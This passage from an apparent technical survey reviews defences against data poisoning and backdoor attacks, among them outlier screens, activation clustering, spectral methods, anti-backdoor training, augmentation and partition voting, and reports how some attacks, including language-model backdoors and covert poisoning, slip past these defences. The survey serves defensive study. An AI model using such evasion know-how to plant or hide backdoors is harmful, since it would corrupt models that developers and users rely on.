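More recent tests are less favourable to Sever. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows the training data and the model but not the defence. Their attack balances the damage from each poisoned example against the risk of detection. They tried it on data about loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with up to 45% of the training set poisoned. They argue that such high shares are realistic for sensor data, because many devices have the same maker and the same security flaw.

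The tests covered three existing defences: Sever; TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the examples with the smallest errors; and Huber regression, which reduces the influence of large errors. Stealthy attacks did less damage to an unprotected model than aggressive ones did. But when the attacker put most weight on stealth, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it would have been with no defence.

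TRIM deletes the examples that have the largest errors from a fitted line. With enough poison, the line moves so far towards the poisoned examples that the clean ones have the larger errors, and TRIM deletes those instead. In a small artificial test, it began to miss poison when around 24% of the data was poisoned, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned examples.

The main experiments probably made some defences look worse than they are. Because up to 45% of the data could be poisoned, the researchers set the defences that need a fixed quota to reject 40% of the data at every poison level. If only 5% was poisoned, at least seven out of eight rejected examples would have been clean. Some of the measured harm therefore comes from deleting too much data, and a better estimate of the poison fraction would have reduced it.

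Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that does not need this estimate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. BayesClean keeps examples close to the prediction, removes those well outside the margin, and flags the ones in between for inspection, though in the experiments the researchers deleted the flagged examples. Poison that disagrees with the clean data widens the margin, so the rule adapts to the amount of poison without a fixed quota.

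BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poison fractions and did better than most above roughly 20–30%. A method that uses a small trusted dataset also did well, except on house prices. Small neural networks were sometimes less accurate with BayesClean than with no defence. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about BayesClean, so they do not show whether it would withstand the kind of attack that defeated the five older screens.

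### Attackers who know less

Both sets of attacks relied on information that a real attacker might not have. Koh and colleagues tested the attacks with some of that information wrong. In one test the defender stopped training after a single pass through the Enron data, and in another used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected. The attacks still worked against four of the five screens, but the fifth, the loss screen, reduced the damage significantly because its scores depend on the model the defender actually trains. Keeping the training method secret may therefore help a little if the defender uses the loss screen.

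Not knowing the defence seems to be a smaller handicap. The attacks on spam filters passed all five screens at once, and the regression attacks worked without being designed for any particular defence. But in every test the attacker had the exact clean training data. A real attacker might have nearly all of a public dataset but would have to guess at a bank's private records from similar data, so the results are a better guide to the risk for public data than for private data.

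The label-switching attack's weak result suggests that someone who can change only labels, such as a dishonest annotator, would struggle to do this much damage to a screened dataset. The attacker also needs to control a large enough share of the data. Adding three examples per 100 clean ones would take only about 124 emails in the Enron set but more than 12 million images in LAION-400M, far more than an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on lapsed domains.

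A spam filter that suddenly misclassifies 24% of its mail would be easy to notice, although its owner would not know which training examples to delete. Targeted and backdoor attacks are harder to notice and need far less poison. According to Koh and colleagues, one targeted attack used about 50 poisoned examples to cause an error on a single image, and an early backdoor attack required no knowledge of the model or its training data.

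## Screening with a trained network's internal representations

Backdoor poison can look almost the same as clean data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes one attack that labels a photograph of an aeroplane "bird" and uses a single grey pixel as the trigger. Photographs in the same class differ from one another by far more than one pixel. The researchers' screen found too weak a signal in the pixels themselves to detect the poison, but it worked well on the representations inside a trained network.

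### Why poison separates inside a network

Training strengthens the features that help a network predict the labels. A trigger nearly always appears with the attacker's label, so it predicts that label very well, and a network that learns the backdoor responds strongly to the trigger.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives a second reason. If an attacker puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit", the network classifies them the same way as real speed-limit signs but relies on different features, those of a stop sign plus the sticker. The network also has to tell ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs, so it must represent the two differently, and the poisoned pictures stay close to the stop signs. Training creates no similar pressure to separate one genuine speed-limit sign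 from another.

This leads to a procedure that most of the methods below share.

1. Train a network on all the data, including the suspect examples.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its representation, usually from one of the last layers.
3. Within each class, look for a group of representations that does not belong.
4. Delete or relabel that group and train again.

Poison that affects the detector is a problem for most outlier screens, but these screens depend on that effect. If the first network doesn't learn the trigger, its representations may not distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

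### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues record the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, called activations, and sort them by class. They reduce each input's activations to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are thousands. They then split each class into two clusters using k-means, a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages.

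K-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The researchers tried three ways to make that decision.

- Train a new model without the cluster and use it to classify the cluster's examples. If it mostly gives them their existing label, they are probably clean. If it mostly gives them some other label, they are probably poisoned, and that label is probably the true one.
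- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, while a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.
- Measure how well separated the clusters are with a standard statistic, the silhouette score. Poisoned classes usually scored higher, but the ranges overlapped.

Training a new model was the most reliable test and also the slowest.

When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature at the end. It also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which might have led k-means to separate the digits instead of the poison.

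They also found a repair that needed less training than starting again. They gave the poisoned digits their true labels and continued training on those alone for 14 passes, whereas a new model needed 80 passes through the full dataset. The error rate fell from about 33% to below 2% in every class.

In all these tests, poisoned examples made up roughly a tenth to a third of the affected class. If the share were much smaller, the best division into two clusters might split the clean examples instead of separating them from the poisoned ones.

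### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues apply the variance filter from the previous section to the network's representations of each class, scoring examples along the direction in which the representations vary most. To set the cutoff, the defender guesses the largest number of poisoned examples a class could contain, deletes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains.

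The method works only if poison adds enough variance. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation is a distance |Δ| from the average clean one, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance along the line between them.

With ε = 0.05 and |Δ| = 10, the overall average is 0.5 from the clean average and 9.5 from the poisoned one, which adds a variance of 0.95 × 0.5² + 0.05 × 9.5² = 4.75. If the examples within each group have a variance of 1 in every direction, the direction between the two averages has a total variance of 5.75 and stands out. With |Δ| = 2, the poison adds only 0.19, for a total of 1.19. Real classes vary more in some directions than in others, so another direction, perhaps one that reflects the background of the photographs, could easily have a higher variance, and the screen would then rank the examples by background.

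Tran and colleagues proved that the poison is separable if |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, the guarantee requires |Δ| to be at least about 11, so the first example falls just short, though the researchers did not try to find the smallest sufficient distance. For ε = 0.005, the required distance rises to about 35.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. Before screening, the backdoors worked on 74% to nearly 100% of test images with the trigger. After screening and retraining, the rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case the screen missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working.

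The screen deletes many clean examples because the defender does not know which class is poisoned. If the defender allows for 500 poisoned images per class, the algorithm removes 750 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 7,500 in total. If only one class is poisoned, with 500 images, at least 7,000 of the removed images are clean. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but accuracy on rare kinds of example might fall more.

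### How whitening recovers weaker signals

A shift may be small compared with the overall variation but large compared with the variation in its own direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) makes such shifts easier to detect by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction.

Suppose the clean examples in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 0.2 in direction B. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and have the same spread, but their mean is 2 units from the clean mean along B.

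| Direction | Clean variance | Added by poison | Clean variance after whitening | Added by poison after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1 | 4.75 |

Before whitening, the data vary most along A, which is unrelated to the poison. Whitening divides distances along B by 0.2, so the poison's shift of 2 along B becomes 10 and B stands out. Whitening would not help if the poison lay 2 units away along A, because that shift would shrink to 0.2.

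The defender has to measure the clean spread without knowing which examples are clean. An ordinary estimate from all the data would put the variance along B at 0.23. Whitening with that estimate would give both directions a variance of exactly 1 and erase the signal. SPECTRE avoids this by using robust estimates of the average and spread. It then scores the whitened examples along the directions that still vary too much and removes those with the highest scores.

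Hayase and colleagues reported that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor in every one of their benchmark attacks that had succeeded, including cases that earlier methods could not handle. Later tests by other researchers have been much less favourable.

### Poison that a network learns too quickly

The outlier screens described earlier treat a high training loss as suspicious, but an unusually low loss can be a sign of a backdoor. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss during training. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned examples was close to zero after two passes through the data. A trigger is easier to recognise than an object such as a cat, and the more effective attacks were generally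 learned faster.

Deleting the examples with the lowest loss after a few passes over the training data does not work well. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned examples to succeed. After about 20 passes, many clean examples have a low loss too.

Anti-Backdoor Learning widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples, then uses it to separate them. For the first 20 of 100 passes, whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, the training program raises it again. This holds most clean examples near 0.5, while poisoned ones tend to still fall below it because the network learns them so fast. The program then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, it lowers the loss on the other 99% as usual and raises it on the 1%, which makes the network unlearn the link between the trigger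 and the attacker's class.

Because of this second stage, the defender doesn't have to find all the poisoned data. Even when half of the training data was poisoned, unlearning from 1% of it cut the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, two of the four attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate from 98% to 8%, and clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher than with no defence. It was less effective against triggers blended into the whole image, which still worked 16–25% of the time, perhaps because clean images can contain similar patterns. Even when the data is clean, the method sets aside 1% of it and unlearns it, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points on the three datasets tested.

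### When a trigger is just another feature

Each of these methods looks for a particular trace of poisoning. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no such trace is reliable in general, because a trigger may be no different from a natural feature of the data.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Yet an unaltered collection of cat photographs might well include some cats in hats. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the ordinary ImageNet data answer "tennis ball".

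If an honest collector and an attacker could have produced the same dataset, a screen that uses only the data must return the same result in both cases. It will either miss the attack or flag innocent examples. A defender can avoid this only by assuming something about the clean data or the attack.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural backdoors, using sets of clean images and sets that also contained images with the triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped too much to tell the two kinds of set apart, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than those with triggers.

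The argument shows that each screen depends on an assumption that an attacker may be able to violate, but not that the screens are useless.

| Method | What it assumes | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Poisoned examples form a separate, smaller cluster within their class | Poison whose representations mix with the clean ones |
| Spectral signatures | Poison dominates the direction of greatest variance, and the defender can guess how much there is | A small shift, or a class that naturally varies a lot |
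| SPECTRE | The defender can estimate the clean spread, and poison is unusual compared with it | A shift in a direction where clean examples also vary widely |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The network learns the trigger faster than ordinary features, and the trigger points to one class | A trigger that the network learns slowly |

Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks designed to keep poisoned and clean representations together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses clean-label poison, meaning that the poisoned images are correctly labelled, and the trigger is not visible in them. The researchers tested a spectral screen on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. They told it which class was poisoned and let it flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that filters of this kind suit mislabelled images with a fixed patch,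 and that many established defences struggle when the trigger changes from one image to the next.

As in the spam example, a provenance record could still separate the cases, for instance by showing that every cat in a hat came from one new account. It may also not matter who added a feature, since a developer probably does not want hats to mean "cat" either way. A picture of a tennis ball, however, should be labelled "tennis ball".

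### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples in the dataset. They define a feature as any property an input either has or lacks. Its strength at k is how much the model's average output on examples with the feature changes when the number of such examples in the training data rises from k to k + 1.

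An effective backdoor must have a strong effect at some point as triggered images are added to the training data. Suppose the model gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.02 when the training data contains no triggered images, and 0.98 when it contains 500. The average gain is 0.96/500, or about 0.002 per image, so at least one image must add at least that much. If a natural feature had a stronger effect, it would make a better backdoor, and the defender would have good reason to find it first.

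To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that image based on which other images the network was trained on. The formula's weights estimate how much training on each of the other images helps a network classify that image. Poisoned images help one another a lot because they share a trigger, so the detector searches for a group of images with unusually high weights between them.

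The detector starts with a random group of images and swaps members in and out as long as the total improves, because checking every possible group would take far too long. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scores each image by how often it ends up in the final group. The researchers usually deleted the top-scoring 10%.

The paper compares the detector with four others in eight settings. The table shows four of these and gives the share of triggered test images that the retrained model classified correctly, so higher is better. The fifth method, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that training on poison does not improve accuracy on clean data.

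| Attack | Poison fraction | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 20% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 11% | 11% | 13% | No result | 85% | 84% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 51% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 52% | 71% | 85% |

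Activation clustering and SPECTRE made little difference in most of the eight settings. The strongest-feature detector was the only one that worked well in all eight, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point.

The new assumption also failed in one setting with 5% poison. Half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the backdoor to work fully. Adding more poisoned images made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem, but a real defender would not know to make that change. Few defenders could train 100,000 networks, even small ones.

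### A few verified examples

Having some examples whose status is known also satisfies the need for assumptions. Many defences use a reference set of clean examples, often between 100 and several thousand, but the set may itself contain corrupted data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study, *Meta-Sift*, in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned images and missed more than 86% of the clean-label ones. The 2023 study also tested five defences that rely on clean reference sets, and all five failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One detector, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in images, did worse than guessing when there was a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones.

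SAGE uses a much smaller set that includes known poisoned examples. In the main tests, the defender had 22 verified CIFAR-10 images, of which 20 were clean (two from each class) and two were poisoned. The poisoned images show what this particular attack looks like, so the defender doesn't have to suspect everything that differs from the clean ones.

No detector could learn reliably from 22 images, so Han and colleagues trained a network on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. They did not adjust it afterwards, which means that the poison could not affect it. SAGE compares each suspect image with all the verified ones and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

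score = (sum of e^(τs) over the poisoned examples) / (sum of e^(τs) over all the verified examples)

Here s is the similarity between the two images' representations, with a maximum of 1, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. With τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.83. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.6, it would score 0.27. SAGE deletes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

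The researchers first tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks designed to make a network misclassify one chosen image, each at three strengths and with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, down from 15–100%. It deleted 1.5–2.0% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. Another defence, EPIC, which drops examples with isolated gradients, matched SAGE's 5% against one of the attacks but deleted about 20,000 images, compared with SAGE's 900. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset, SAGE found only half of the poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

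Clean-label backdoors were harder to stop. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. FLARE is a recent screen that clusters activations from all of a network's hidden layers.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% (95%) | 4% (90%) | 12% (90%) | 5% (54%) | 13% (93%) |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% (95%) | 89% (95%) | 90% (94%) | 7% (55%) | 27% (95%) |
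| Wicked-Blended | 94% (95%) | 94% (94%) | 56% (94%) | 10% (46%) | 46% (95%) |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% (95%) | 94% (94%) | 76% (94%) | 7% (49%) | 34% (94%) |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated one backdoor and had no effect on the other three, so success against one attack is weak evidence that a defence will work against another. FLARE stopped all four but ruined the model's accuracy. SAGE kept accuracy high but left backdoors that worked on 27–46% of attempts, which is still often enough to be useful to an attacker.

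Class balance in the verified set mattered more than the set's size. With clean examples drawn at random instead of two from each class, SAGE deleted roughly 1,500–2,200 clean images, several times as many as with the balanced set.

Finding two poisoned examples could be the hardest part. If 1% of the data is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poisoned images they see, they would have to inspect about 1,400 random images on average to find two. SAGE therefore seems best suited to cleaning up after an incident has already exposed some of the poisoned images. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the 20 "clean" examples is poisoned, or if an attacker deliberately makes the poisoned images unlike one another.

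### Recent screens for images and network traffic

A defender without any verified examples can try to reconstruct the trigger. In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) train networks with only one or two layers of image filters. These networks can learn a simple trigger but are poor at recognising ordinary objects, so the images they classify most confidently are likely to be poisoned. In the 20 most confidently classified images in each class, the method looks for pixels that strongly influence the classification and hardly vary between images, as the pixels of a fixed trigger would. It pastes the pattern these pixels form onto images from other classes to check that it changes how the network classifies them, then trains a detector to find every image that contains the pattern. The defender also gets a picture of the trigger,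 which makes the result easier to check.

The table gives average F1 scores for finding the poisoned images across 80 experiments, each with 10% of the training data poisoned. AGPD and SCAn, two methods that work on a network's internal signals, also used ten clean images per class.

| Classes poisoned | Trigger | Variance-based | Anti-Backdoor Learning | AGPD | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Opaque | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
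| One | Partly transparent | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| All | Opaque | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| All | Partly transparent | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SCAn worked very well when one class was poisoned but failed when all were, probably because it looks for classes that are unusual compared with the rest. The new method also performed poorly on faint triggers when every class was poisoned, and on Tiny ImageNet it detected none that were 90% transparent. It assumes a small, fixed trigger, so it would need changes to handle one that moves.

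Screens that work on images do not reliably work on other kinds of data. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues tested the older screens on a small network that detects botnets, groups of hijacked computers, from records of their traffic. When 714 records, or 0.5% of the data, were poisoned, spectral signatures flagged 1,000 records, of which about five were poisoned, roughly as many as in a random sample of that size. SPECTRE often failed to finish, and activation clustering never identified the poison. The researchers suspect that representations in small, simple networks are structured differently from those in the large image networks these screens were designed for.

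Their own defence uses traffic features instead of representations. It keeps the four most informative of about 1,100 features, since an effective trigger is likely to use those, and clusters the records labelled harmless. It assumes the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on that cluster and the known malicious records. It then adds the clusters the model fits best, retrains, and repeats until it has accepted 80% of them. For a detector built from decision trees, deleting the rest cut the attack's success rate from 51–88% to at most 6.5% and left F1 between 0.86 and 0.97. For a neural network, F1 was only 0.46–0.65, too low for most uses. With a stealthier trigger, 31–65% of the poison ended up in the accepted clusters, although that attack was less effective to begin with.

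Attackers also target models trained on program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the spectral method for these models. Every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Covert poisoning that these screens miss can also corrupt language models, as a later section explains.

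## Training methods that limit what poison can do

The screens described so far are all meant to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, and each misses some kinds of poison. Other defences change the training itself so that a few bad examples have less influence even if nobody finds them.

### Cropping, blending and cutting images

Developers mostly use augmentation to make models more accurate, but it also affects what a network can learn from a small pattern. Random cropping, the simplest kind, shifts an image slightly each time it comes up in training and cuts off whatever crosses the edge. This sometimes removes a trigger in the corner but only moves one in the middle.

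Mixup blends two whole images, A and B, along with their labels:

new image = λ × image A + (1 − λ) × image B

new label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

The program draws λ at random between 0 and 1. If image A shows a truck, image B shows a deer and λ is 0.7, the network trains on a picture that is 70% truck and 30% deer, with a label in the same proportions.

CutMix copies a rectangle from one image onto the same place in another and divides the label between the two images' classes in proportion to area. In a 32 × 32 pixel image with λ = 0.75, the rectangle is 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image.

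Suppose a poisoned truck image has a 4 × 4 trigger in the centre, and the program pastes a rectangle from a deer image onto it at a random position. The rectangle hides the whole trigger about 14% of the time and part of it another 25%. When the trigger is hidden, the network must learn "truck" from the rest of the image. If the program instead pastes a rectangle from the truck image onto the deer image, it copies the whole trigger 14% of the time, and the resulting image's label is three-quarters "deer". Both effects make the trigger a worse predictor of the label. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) describes this as spreading the trigger across images of all classes, so that it no longer indicates a single class.

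Mixup is less effective against a visible trigger, because the trigger fades in the same proportion as its label. It may work better against targeted clean-label poison, which bends the decision boundary around one chosen image. Mixup trains the network to change its answer gradually between any two examples, which makes it harder for the poison to create a small region where the network gives the wrong label.

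### Tests of strong augmentation

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020). To create a backdoor, they put a 4 × 4 patch on either all or 10% of the training images in one class. They then added the patch to test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

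| Training | Attack success, all patched | Clean accuracy, all patched | Attack success, 10% patched | Clean accuracy, 10% patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

When every image in the class had the patch, the ordinary network learned the patch and largely ignored the objects. Training with CutMix forced the network to learn the objects too, which explains why accuracy rose by nine percentage points.

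The researchers also tried gradient matching, a targeted attack that slightly alters 1% of the training images. Training on those images pushes the network in much the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would. In the adaptive version, the attacker designed the poison using a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's network.

| Training | Basic attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
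|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout (blacks out a random square) | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp (trains on the hardest of several cutout copies) | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Cropping and flipping alone did not stop this attack. The title's claim of no accuracy trade-off holds for CutMix and for mixup of two images, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time against both. The two strongest methods lowered accuracy by five or six points. Each success rate comes from about 20 runs, so CutMix may have done better against the adaptive attack than against the basic one by chance.

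CutMix is still a common point of comparison. For example, *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) used 30 passes of CutMix training to try to repair a model that already had a backdoor.

### When the trigger survives

CutMix hides or cuts up triggers that are small patches, but some triggers take other forms. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that warp the whole image slightly, add a reflection, or use an ordinary object such as a pair of glasses. Any large piece of a warped image presumably still carries the warp, and half a pair of glasses still looks like glasses. If the trigger is also a natural feature, like the hats on ImageNet's cats, an augmentation strong enough to destroy it would also destroy useful information.

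An attacker can also insert backdoors through the augmentation program itself. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) presents three, so developers who borrow augmentation code need to inspect it.

Some newer defences alter every image much more heavily. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to encode each image with a fixed set of 512 learned patterns, then rebuilds the image from that encoding. The rebuilt image keeps the object but loses most of an attacker's fine changes. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of two targeted attacks from about 45% to zero and that of a clean-label backdoor from 44% to 1.6%, with accuracy of 91–95%.

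Ordinary JPEG compression did almost as well in the same tests. It also stopped both targeted attacks and cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.8%, with accuracy of 90–93%. A third method, from *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), adds as much noise to each image as it can without changing the model's prediction. It reduced the attacks' success rates to 0–8%. None of these attacks was designed to survive compression or rebuilding, so the results probably overstate how well all three defences work.

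Text is harder to augment than images because sentences can't be averaged the way mixup averages pictures. Paraphrasing is the nearest equivalent, but it has worked poorly so far. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested it on models that write by filling in hidden words. A backdoor triggered by an emoji still worked 95% of the time, while the share of answers that passed a quality check fell from 83% to 66%. That test apparently paraphrased users' prompts, not the training text. Paraphrasing the training text also failed against the covert poison in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which a later section covers.

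Defenders can also plant their own backdoor. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender poisons 1% of a language model's instruction data so that the model treats the defender's and the attacker's triggers alike, then trains the shared behaviour away. This brought attack success close to zero for every type of trigger tested. Poisoning less of the data did not reliably stop triggers that were whole sentences or grammatical patterns.

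### Training many models and letting them vote

Unlike these methods, the one described in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) comes with a proof. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k subsets. For images, the program adds up the pixel values, divides by k, and uses the remainder as the subset number. The developer trains a separate model on each subset, then classifies a new image by running every model and choosing the class predicted most often.

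The rule assigns each example to a subset based only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move other examples between subsets by adding poison. Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes one subset, and at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a photograph, with 700 votes for "dog" and 300 for "fox". In the worst case, each change to the training data moves one vote from "dog" to "fox" and narrows the gap of 400 by two. After 200 changes the vote is tied at 500 each. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed list. If "dog" comes first, the prediction withstands 200 changes, and if "fox" comes first, it withstands 199. In general:

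changes tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the limit is the lowest result for any rival. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may fall in different subsets, so the photograph's classification withstands only 100 alterations, or 99 if "fox" wins ties.

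This certificate requires no assumption about what the poison looks like. It covers a single prediction, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues' bound for outlier removal covers average loss. But the certificate guarantees only that the prediction would stay the same, and the prediction may be wrong. Training must also be exactly repeatable, which means sorting the examples and fixing all the random choices in advance.

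### What partitioning costs

With more models, the certificate can cover more changes, because k models can never tolerate more than k/2. But each model then has less data to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. "Changes tolerated" is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified, and training time is the total on one graphics processor.

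| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
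| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None | 5 hours |

The method suits handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against nine changes in the 50,000 training images lowered accuracy to 70%, compared with well over 90% for ordinary training.

This approach loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, as when a contractor labels photographs from the defender's own cameras. All the models can then share visual features learned from all the images without using labels, and each model uses only the labels in its own subset. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test images could tolerate 392 changed training labels.

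Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested partitioning on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. They made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, so total training time fell from 5.3 hours for one network to 2.9 hours for 16. Classifying the 50,000 test images took 78 seconds with 16 networks, compared with 14 seconds for one. The bigger drawback was the loss of accuracy, from 53% with one network to 36% with three and 18% with 16.

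Voting can help well beyond the certified limit, which is at most eight changes for 16 networks. With a one-pixel trigger on 1,281 training images, the backdoor worked 67% of the time against a single network and less than 1% of the time against the vote. Each of the 16 networks was trained on only about 80 of the poisoned images, too few to learn such a faint trigger. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels was far easier to learn, and with 384 poisoned images, or 24 per network, it worked against the vote 97% of the time.

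*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger certificates by reusing each example in several subsets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Larger improvements would then have to come from models that need fewer examples rather than from better voting schemes.

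### Certificates for language models

Pre-trained language models can learn a new task from few examples, so they are better suited to partitioning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy trained on 100 of the 50,000 examples.

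For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make a particular wrong tool win the vote. That is almost the maximum for 500 models, so the models must have agreed nearly unanimously. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The main comparison did not include a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much the partitioning reduced accuracy.

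Running all 500 copies one after another on a single processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

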